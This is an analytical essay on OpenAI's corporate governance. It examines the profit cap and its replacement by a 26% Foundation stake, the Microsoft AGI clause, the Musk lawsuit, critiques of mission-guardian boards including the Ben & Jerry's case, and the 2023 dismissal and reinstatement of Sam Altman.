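To illustrate the second effect, suppose the investor can receive at most $1 billion and the company must choose between two plans. A careful plan would make the investor's holding worth $1 billion for certain. A reckless plan would make it worth either $10 billion or nothing, with equal probability. Without the cap, the reckless plan is worth $5 billion to the investor on average, so an investor who cares only about money prefers it. With the cap, it is worth only $500 million on average, so the same investor prefers the careful plan.

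The cap loses this effect when the sums are smaller. If the careful plan is worth $100 million and the reckless one gives even odds of $1 billion or nothing, the investor prefers the reckless one with or without the cap. A limit of 100 times the original investment is high enough that many such choices would fall below it. A fixed cap may even encourage haste, since investors who are sure of reaching it can do better only by reaching it sooner. The reported 20% annual rise in the cap would have reduced that motive, but it would also have left less money for the nonprofit.

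OpenAI's account of the cap omits a further problem. The cap redirected the most extreme profits from investors to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. Suppose investors and employees can claim a total of $1 trillion. If the company pays out exactly $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets nothing. If the company instead has an even chance of paying out $10 trillion or nothing, the nonprofit gets $4.5 trillion on average. A nonprofit that cared mainly about its income would therefore be more eager to gamble than any investor in the company.

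So the cap could work only if the nonprofit's directors put the mission above the nonprofit's own wealth. OpenAI also tried to protect their judgement from personal interest. Only a minority could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Even so, after dismissing Altman in November 2023, the board reversed its decision within days.

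### The cap compared with a 26% stake

Since October 2025, all shareholders in OpenAI Group have owned ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

Whether this was a good exchange for the nonprofit depends on how much the company eventually pays out. Let D be the total that all its owners receive, and C the most that capped investors and employees could have claimed. In a simplified version of the old arrangement, the nonprofit gets D − C, or nothing if D is smaller than C. Under the new one, it gets 0.26D. The two are equal when D − C = 0.26D, or D = C/0.74. The table assumes C is $1 trillion.

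| Total payouts (D) | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The cap pays the nonprofit less than the stake in ordinary success but far more in extreme success. If D will be either $1 trillion or $10 trillion, the cap gives the nonprofit more on average when the chance of $10 trillion is above about 4%. A company that expects to build AGI can hardly dismiss that chance, although a nonprofit might reasonably prefer a smaller sum that it is more likely to get.

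The value of C is unknown because OpenAI has never fully disclosed the caps. Documents it gave investors reportedly put the maximum for its earliest backers, including Microsoft, at about $100 billion. If C were $100 billion, the nonprofit would do better under the cap than with its stake once payouts passed $135 billion. Later investors raised C, but it would have had to reach $370 billion for the stake to match the cap even at OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

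The calculation also leaves out dilution. When OpenAI Group sells new shares to raise money, the Foundation owns a smaller percentage of the company, though each share may be worth more. By September 2026 the Foundation's holding was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain.

The table omits the Foundation's warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation will receive "significant additional equity", and the higher the price, the more shares it will get. The warrant would therefore help in roughly the circumstances of the table's last row, where the Foundation has lost the most. But to make up the whole loss, it would have to raise the Foundation's share of the payouts from 26% to 90%. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but other shareholders seem very unlikely to have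 agreed to such a large increase.

Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the tenfold target gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution, which could influence its decisions about releasing models. The concern is reasonable, but the old arrangement had a similar fault, because under the cap the nonprofit gained nothing from growth until the company's payouts exceeded C, after which it received all further gains.

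### Why OpenAI dropped the cap

OpenAI's main reason for removing the cap was the cost of computing. In December 2024 it pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI, and wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Altman gave another reason in a letter that OpenAI published in May 2025. He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies.

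SoftBank made up to $20 billion of its investment in OpenAI conditional on the change. Its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a first payment of $10 billion and a second of up to $30 billion. The second payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI recapitalised its "economic waterfall", the rules on how much each group of owners receives and in what order, by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early 2026.

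Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) described the condition more broadly, as a transition to a for-profit company, but SoftBank's published terms concern only the payouts. This helps explain why OpenAI could still expect the money after announcing in May that the nonprofit would stay in control. Some investors may also have wanted the nonprofit to give up control. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that investors in OpenAI's two latest rounds at the time, including SoftBank's, could reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines.

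SoftBank paid the last $22.5 billion of its investment in OpenAI on 26 December 2025, two months after the recapitalisation, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025).

Altman's point about competition is partly right. If Anthropic and others offer investors ordinary shares, a company that caps returns will raise less money or have to offer something else. But competition also tends to hold profits down. If it made enormous profits unlikely, the cap would seldom apply, and investors would lose little by accepting it. SoftBank's condition suggests that at least one large investor thought profits above the cap, which OpenAI had promised to the public, were likely enough to matter.

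OpenAI has a better argument about timing. Under the cap, the nonprofit might have waited decades for its money, whereas it can now sell or borrow against its shares. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, and that its holding grows as the company succeeds. The Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", which includes technical work to reduce AI's risks.

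Getting money early is valuable only if the Foundation spends it early, and so far it has been slow to do so. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of what its shares are worth.

Not For Private Gain treats the exchange as acceptable if the stake and warrant together match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, and otherwise as a loss for the public. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the old caps and the terms of the warrant.

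Whichever side is right about the nonprofit's income, OpenAI's other shareholders now gain from every further increase in the company's value. The investor in the earlier example, who preferred the careful plan after reaching the cap, would now prefer the reckless one.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

In addition to capping investors' returns, OpenAI limited Microsoft's access to its technology by contract. From 2019, Microsoft could license and sell what OpenAI built before AGI, but not AGI itself, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. In principle, the nonprofit could then decide that it was safest not to sell AGI at all.

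Such a clause requires someone to declare that AGI has arrived. At first only OpenAI could do so, which gave it leverage over Microsoft, its largest partner, because a declaration would cut Microsoft off. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The Charter's definition of AGI was also too vague for a commercial contract. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through its later versions. A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

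That definition changed the purpose of the clause, because a very profitable chatbot could count as AGI and a system more capable than any human might not if it earned too little. It also tied the clause to the profit cap, so the nonprofit could withhold the technology from Microsoft only once OpenAI could pay its early investors in full.

The restructuring of October 2025 weakened the clause further. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

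Under the latest terms, from April 2026, even the payments no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*). Microsoft keeps a licence until 2032, but other companies can now obtain one too. Willison takes these terms to mean that the AGI clause is dead, and for practical purposes he seems to be right.

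Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue is capped at a total of $38 billion, according to AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal*, which puts OpenAI's saving at an estimated $97 billion by 2030. OpenAI has again capped a partner's returns, but this time the surplus stays in the business and benefits all its shareholders.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million, sued in 2024 to enforce its original mission. He had left its board in 2018, after the other founders rejected his proposal to take control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit company or by merging OpenAI into Tesla, the carmaker he runs. In 2023 he had founded a competitor, xAI.

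OpenAI (2025) listed four of Musk's claims in its motion for summary judgment: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. The first mattered most for the mission. Musk argued that he had given money for a charitable purpose, and that OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, had used it to build a business for private gain. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

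Musk first asked the court to stop OpenAI from abandoning its mission while the case was pending. The court refused, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a later filing.

State attorneys general normally enforce a charity's purpose, and a donor generally has no more right to do so than anyone else. Musk relied on a statute that he said protects people a charity has asked for donations, and the two sides were still arguing over this during the trial, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers answered that his gifts came with no conditions and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

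On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the verdict was only advisory but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jurors answered questions only about the time limit, so the court never decided who was right. They found that any harm to Musk had occurred before the cut-off dates, which ran from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim.

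Time limits on lawsuits make it harder to enforce a company's mission, because the company can move away from it slowly. If a donor had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit still controlled everything and would receive the surplus profits. By the time OpenAI proposed to remove the cap, the earlier steps were too old to challenge. Musk was an awkward advocate for the mission, though, because he had proposed a for-profit OpenAI under his own control.

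The attorneys general achieved much more without a trial. They obtained 20 concessions, including the adoption of the Charter and the rule on safety decisions, in return for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. A private donor has no comparable leverage and can ask only for what a court will order.

Musk said that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the ruling would encourage people to "loot charities". Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle, because the jury had substantial evidence for its finding on when the time limit expired, which was a question of fact. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) explains that xAI's separate appeal against OpenAI in the same court concerns alleged theft of trade secrets about data centres,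 not OpenAI's mission.

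## Critics of mission guardians: too weak against money, or too free of investors

OpenAI's profit cap and its right to withhold AGI from Microsoft both depended on the nonprofit's directors being willing to put the mission above money and able to enforce that choice. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

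Critics draw opposite lessons from those five days. Some think directors without a financial stake will usually give way to people who have one, so appointing such directors does little for the public. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but worry more that mission guardians, whom investors cannot remove, will use their power badly. The disagreement matters in practice because any mechanism that lets investors remove bad guardians also lets them remove good ones.

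### Amoral drift

In 2017, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of a company with a social purpose to move towards maximising profit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, applies their idea to OpenAI and Anthropic. Hart and Zingales were thinking of public companies, and their argument holds even if every shareholder has moral concerns.

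Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company that avoids polluting, at a price that reflects the extra profit from polluting. One shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. If her shares have one chance in 10,000 of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth only 50 cents to her, so she sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, and the bidder wins although they would all have preferred a clean company. A board that foresees this may start polluting first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder to profit. Many directors also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholder value.

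Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could resist by moving power from shareholders to a board or a controlling owner, for instance by issuing shares with extra votes or letting the board choose its own members. OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same, but according to the chapter, they were guarding against the wrong people.

### Superstakeholders

An AI start-up needs skilled researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, both of which are scarce. It seldom has the cash for them, and banks rarely lend to companies that may soon fail, so it offers shares or other claims on future profits instead. The chapter calls employees and suppliers who accept large claims "superstakeholders".

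Owning shares changes what employees want from the company. Suppose a risky plan gives even odds that the company becomes five times as valuable or fails. An employee who earns only a salary has little to gain from the plan and might lose their job. An employee with $1 million in shares would probably favour it, because the shares would be worth $2.5 million on average. Fear of unemployment would normally make that employee more cautious, but rivals are eager to hire anyone who can build frontier models.

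Superstakeholders also have more leverage than ordinary investors, who have already handed over their money. Even when a board controls every vote, employees can resign and a supplier can withhold computing power.

OpenAI had superstakeholders of both kinds. In February 2024 its employees sold shares at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion, much of it reportedly as credit for Microsoft's cloud. Altman had acknowledged in 2023 that OpenAI could hardly function without Microsoft's servers.

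Roberto Tallarita, the law professor who first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, argues that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much capital. Fried and Reiter quote him and also cite Gad Weiss on staged financing, in which investors pay in instalments and can set conditions for the next payment, as SoftBank did with OpenAI in 2025. Weiss adds that a founder who is hard to replace has similar leverage.

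The Harvard chapter considers two ways to change these incentives. A company could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals and fewer if accidents occur. But someone has to measure safety, and if a board that has begun to drift does it, its measurements will drift too. Such grants also usually pay out after about three years. The worst dangers may take longer to appear, but employees would be reluctant to wait decades for their pay.

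The company could instead borrow money to pay people in cash. Legal scholars have designed bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if it abandons them. Owners who made the company abandon those goals would then lose money. But it would be hard to find lenders who will accept a poor return for the sake of the mission and lend as much as frontier AI needs. The chapter concludes that people who take the danger seriously should not leave it to companies to solve.

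The theory explains why legal control can be worth so little, but its premise that AI companies can't pay in cash is out of date. Anthropic now has enough cash to replace much of its employees' stock with salary, although researchers who expect shares to rise might prefer an employer that still offers them.

### Why guardians might do too much

Fried and Reiter start from the difficulty of rewarding guardians for good work. Investors can pay an ordinary chief executive in shares because the share price is a rough measure of profit. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether AI "benefits all of humanity", so a company can't write a contract that pays its guardians more when they serve the mission well. If the guardians, whom Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals", also choose their own successors, nobody can vote them out.

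People in that position may be timid, as the other critics expect, but they may also be reckless or pursue causes of their own. Fried and Reiter use the term "double trouble" for cases in which guardians both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They think this has happened at OpenAI and at an ice cream company, two of the three companies that have ever had both guardians with power over investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit.

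In many countries, judges also hold power without performance pay or elections, and they too can make bad decisions. But they must usually give reasons, and a higher court can reverse them. Neither constraint applied to OpenAI's directors in 2023.

### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the ice cream maker's social mission and brand integrity. Nine of the eleven seats went to directors who chose their own successors. Unilever filled the other two and appointed the chief executive, who ran the finances and operations.

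Unilever and the board avoided open conflict for about 20 years. The board says that in 2008 its objections persuaded Unilever to keep open a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose closure would have badly hurt the local economy.

In July 2020 the board of Ben & Jerry's told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in the territories Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law forbids companies that sell in Israel from refusing customers in the settlements, so the local licensee, Avi Zinger, kept selling in both. On 19 July 2021 the company announced that it would not renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, also promised to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", and the board publicly disowned that promise.

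Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion, and at least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million. The directors' actions led Unilever to settle a lawsuit in June 2022 by replacing Zinger's licence, which was about to expire, with permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

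Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in 2022 and again in 2024. In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year limit on the directors' terms, which removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors have challenged the changes in court.

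The board's role in the losses is less certain than Fried and Reiter's account suggests. Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the announcement, and rising commodity prices had reduced its expected profit margin. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, puts the fall in market value at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but other events in that period could also have contributed, including Unilever's failed bid for a large GSK business. The lawsuits and the pension funds' sales are easier to blame on the board. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

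The case shows that unaccountable directors can damage both investors and their own cause. It supports the opposite criticism, that mission guardians are too weak against money, almost as well. The directors failed because Unilever controlled the business and could transfer the Israeli part of it without their consent. They seem not to have understood this before announcing their decision. With more power they might have got their way, at a still higher cost to Unilever.

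### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk differ

Two large, successful companies appear to be counterexamples to Fried and Reiter's argument. A charitable trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, holds about 80% of the votes in the chocolate maker Hershey and can appoint all its directors. A foundation whose board members also choose their own successors appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have outside investors, and neither has suffered a crisis like OpenAI's.

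Fried and Reiter answer that these guardians need profits to do their job. The Hershey trust exists to pay for a school, so its trustees would breach their duty if they let the company sacrifice profits for other aims. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must give the company's business and research a stable basis, and it needs dividends to support medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work. Investors and guardians therefore want much the same thing, whereas OpenAI's guardians may have to stop a profitable product because it is dangerous.

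The distinction is convincing, but it weakens the case for using these companies as a model. Guardians cause little trouble at Hershey because they seldom have reason to overrule investors, whereas an AI company has guardians so that they can do exactly that. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake puts it somewhat closer to Hershey's position, since it can give away more money if the business does well. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the foundation's directors less willing to sacrifice profit.

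Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer some evidence that people who answer to nobody can still run a business well. The Harvard chapter cites research by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen finding that foundation-controlled companies are relatively successful financially. It also reports that some distance between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep the profit motive from taking over.

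### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On the morning of 17 November 2023, the OpenAI nonprofit's board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive. The board fully controlled OpenAI's business and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Its members had no duty to make a profit for those investors.

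At noon, on a video call without Brockman, the other four directors told Altman they were firing him and removing him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made it harder for them to do their work. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. Brockman resigned in protest.

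Microsoft, which held 49% of the business, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It declared its continued support for OpenAI and Murati, then privately pressed for Altman's return. Thrive Capital and other investors also pressed for his return. None of them could vote the directors out, but they could threaten what employees hoped to earn from their shares. Buyers began to withdraw from planned purchases of those shares, and some investors considered writing down their holdings to zero.

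OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them reportedly replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". This reply was unlikely to reassure the staff, but it was a defensible reading of the directors' legal duties, because the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve its business.

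The board also looked for a way to keep the company going without Altman. Sutskever later confirmed in court that the remaining directors had met Anthropic to discuss a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He was "not excited" by the idea. On 19 November the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that they stood by their decision to remove Altman.

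Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new research group. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them, and potentially many of their colleagues, had taken less than a day. Employees could now leave OpenAI together and keep working for Altman.

On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now publicly regretted it. On 22 November the board gave in. Altman became chief executive again, D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, and the other directors left. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

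Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. Sutskever left later that year and founded Safe Superintelligence, and Murati eventually left to start her own competitor. In a podcast interview that came up at the 2026 trial, Altman gave an account his critics could accept, saying that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a governance failure of its own (California Insider).

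### What the directors swore to

Several people involved in Altman's dismissal testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and they talked mainly about honesty. Most accounts, however, treat the dismissal as a fight over safety. News reports at the time described directors who feared that Altman was selling products too fast, and a quarrel over a paper in which Toner had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. The trial produced better evidence than these reports because the witnesses were under oath.

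Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document on what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman and on Altman's habit of setting executives against one another. Toner said the process began when Sutskever brought her his concerns, and that the board dismissed Altman for a pattern of behaviour rather than a single act. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

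In recorded testimony, McCauley said that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior staff were worried. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. Murati, who was not a director, said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman told the court that he disagreed with these witnesses' assessments (The Mendocino Voice).

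The evidence is strong that the directors distrusted Altman, but much weaker that they were trying to stop a dangerous product. In press accounts of the trial, the closest they came to saying so was to connect his conduct with the company's purpose. Sutskever said it was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. McCauley doubted that the board could properly oversee the business at a time when safety was about to matter more. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and wrongly told colleagues that it didn't need one, but the jury didn't have to decide whether that was true.

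The board's distrust of the chief executive is hard to separate completely from concern about safety, because outside directors depend on him to tell them what the company's models can do. If they can't believe him, they can't judge whether a release is safe. Still, the evidence better fits a board trying to regain its ability to supervise than one trying to halt a particular technology.

Fried and Reiter charge that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission. The directors clearly failed to replace Altman and lost their own seats, but it is less clear that they made OpenAI more dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones and that the company later dissolved her team. But she had already watched OpenAI become more commercial over several years, and Sutskever, who had wanted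 Altman gone for a year, might have left anyway. Some of those who resigned also took their work elsewhere, including Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic. OpenAI probably lost people who cared about safety sooner than it otherwise would have, which is a smaller claim than Fried and Reiter's.

The danger to investors also passed. They came close to losing nearly everything, but three months later OpenAI was worth $80 billion. Microsoft was better protected than most. Nadella testified that it would still have had a position in the technology if OpenAI had collapsed, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

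### Whether the board could have won

The directors' most obvious mistake was to explain so little. Nadella called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get clear answers about their reasons. The Harvard chapter suggests that the board was too far from OpenAI's daily work to sense how employees and Microsoft would react. If the board had published even part of Sutskever's document, some employees might have hesitated to sign the letter.

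But a fuller explanation might not have been enough. Sutskever had written the document, and he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". They knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, yet both signed the employees' letter. Warning Microsoft early would also have given it more time to organise against the decision.

A successor with the staff's support might have made more difference. The board appointed two chief executives in three days, and the first, Murati, joined the revolt against it. The directors evidently hadn't secured her commitment to defend the dismissal publicly and promise to stay. If she had done so on the first afternoon, employees would have had somebody at OpenAI to follow. Microsoft's offer would still have tempted many people, but they would have had less reason to think the company was finished.

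It is harder to say what employees would have done without shares. No doubt many signed to protect their wealth, as the theory of superstakeholders implies. But according to Sarkari Forms, Campbell testified that she signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

Her testimony points to a problem with reading the letter as a vote, which is that each person's best choice depended on what colleagues would do. Few people want to stay at a company that everyone else is leaving. Suppose that 200 of the 770 employees would have left whatever the others did, that 300 more would have signed once a quarter of the staff had, and that the rest would have signed once half had. The first 200 make up 26% of the staff, so the next 300 sign, which brings the total to 65%, and then everyone else signs.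 If only 150 had been determined to leave, only that 19% of the staff would have signed.

These figures are invented, but they show why 700 signatures don't prove that 700 people cared mainly about money. They also show that the board might have won by changing a fairly small number of minds early on. Cash for employees, a trusted successor or a convincing explanation could each have done that, but the board had none of these in November 2023.

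On balance, the Harvard chapter better explains why the chief executive's dismissal was reversed, while Fried and Reiter better explain why it happened. Investors had no votes, but together with the employees they defeated a board that had all the legal power. Directors who answered to those investors would almost certainly have consulted Microsoft first, and they would have been slow to risk the whole company over doubts about the chief executive's honesty. Whether that restraint is good depends on whether the chief executive can be trusted with AGI.

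Toner and McCauley ended up closer to the critics who think guardians are too weak. In a 2024 article for The Economist, which TIME quotes, they warned that self-regulation by AI companies would be "unenforceable, especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives", and called on governments to play an active role.

### A sample of three

Fried and Reiter count only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose guardians can override investors to pursue a mission that conflicts sharply with profit. Two of the three have had a public crisis. Even if each such arrangement had only a 14% chance of failing, independently of the others, at least two out of three would fail about 5% of the time. Three cases are therefore too few to rule out that most such arrangements would work.

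The three cases also differ too much for a simple count. Ben & Jerry's guardians shared power with an owner and lasted two decades before publicly breaking with it. OpenAI's had complete legal control and failed after four years with outside investors. Anthropic's have held a majority of board appointments only briefly, and a large enough majority of its shareholders can change or end their role. Fried and Reiter also have no comparison group. Ordinary boards, which answer to investors, also mishandle the firing of chief executives and sometimes destroy a great deal of value, but Fried and Reiter don't estimate how often.

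They acknowledge that guardians might work well at other companies, even indefinitely. Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement has to work for the long term, under successors nobody can foresee. That is a good reason to worry about guardians whom nobody can remove, but it rests more on the logic of their argument than on their cases. So does their prediction that few companies will choose such guardians in future. Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Murati adopted guardians at their new companies, though founders may have many reasons to keep control for themselves.

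### A narrower power

Defenders of guardians can reply that the failed dismissal at OpenAI in 2023 doesn't show that a veto over releases would fail. Dismissing a popular founder is much harder than holding back a single model, because it threatens everyone's plans at once and only works if hundreds of people agree to follow somebody else. An employee with $1 million in shares might have lost nearly all of it if OpenAI had collapsed. If delaying one model for a month cut the company's value by 2%, the same employee would lose $20,000, which would hardly justify a mass resignation.

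The reply is sound, but the advantage shrinks as guardians use the veto more. Several long delays in a row could cost employees as much as a failed dismissal, and Fried and Reiter point out that engineers can take an abandoned project to a rival or start a company to pursue it. A veto would be hardest to sustain over a very valuable model that guardians thought should never go on sale, which is when they would need it most.

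In 2023, worried investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. The company's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, TIME reports. Amodei said the company's checks and balances made such a crisis much less likely. These answers reassure investors who fear reckless guardians, but they don't address the concern that guardians are too weak to resist commercial pressure.

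A veto also depends on information. Guardians can't stop a release that they hear about afterwards, and Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. To avoid a veto, a chief executive could describe a model as a minor update or play down a worrying test. The guardians would then need their own access to the models and to the staff who test them. If the chief executive kept misleading them, they would again have to decide whether to dismiss him.

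## The case for a board that must put safety first: OpenAI since 2025

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can stop OpenAI Group from releasing a model. When the Group's directors decide a question of safety, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's original restructuring plan, proposed in December 2024, included neither safeguard and would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI changed course after months of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

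### How the nonprofit kept control

Under the December 2024 plan, a public benefit corporation would have run the business. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and hired staff to pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science" (quoted in Not For Private Gain).

OpenAI could not safely go ahead with its recapitalization if the attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, because they supervise charities. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its assets in California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024, hired outside lawyers and financial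 advisers, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

Opponents of the plan had different motives. Meta, a competitor, urged Bonta to block it, warning that start-ups would learn to use a charity's tax status until they began making money, according to The Markup (2025). The San Francisco Foundation published a petition for Bonta to move OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees published an open letter against the plan on a website called Not For Private Gain. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell joined them, Fortune reports.

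On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office credits the decision to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, later acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with the two states (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). It is hard to tell how much the campaign added, because Jennings had begun her review before most of it. Musk was also trying to block the plan in court, but the attorneys general had a much clearer right to enforce a charity's purpose than Musk did as a donor.

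The announcement did not specify what control would mean. *Not For Private Gain* objected that the new company's directors would still have no duty to put the mission above investors' interests. OpenAI later promised that the company's charter would make the mission guide safety decisions. The attorneys general got a stricter rule, which requires directors to consider only the mission when making those decisions.

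### The power to choose directors

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October 2025, contains the conditions on which Bonta agreed not to object. Delaware's conditions are nearly the same. The Foundation holds special Class N shares, which give its board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

The Foundation can also remove those directors, but the memorandum doesn't call that power "sole". Not For Private Gain explains that a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its original 26% stake against a removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining shares. They couldn't reach that without Microsoft, which held 27%. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

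OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or its main assets, or to create new shares that vote on directors. It needs the same approval to issue more Class N shares or to amend its charter in ways that particularly harm their holder.

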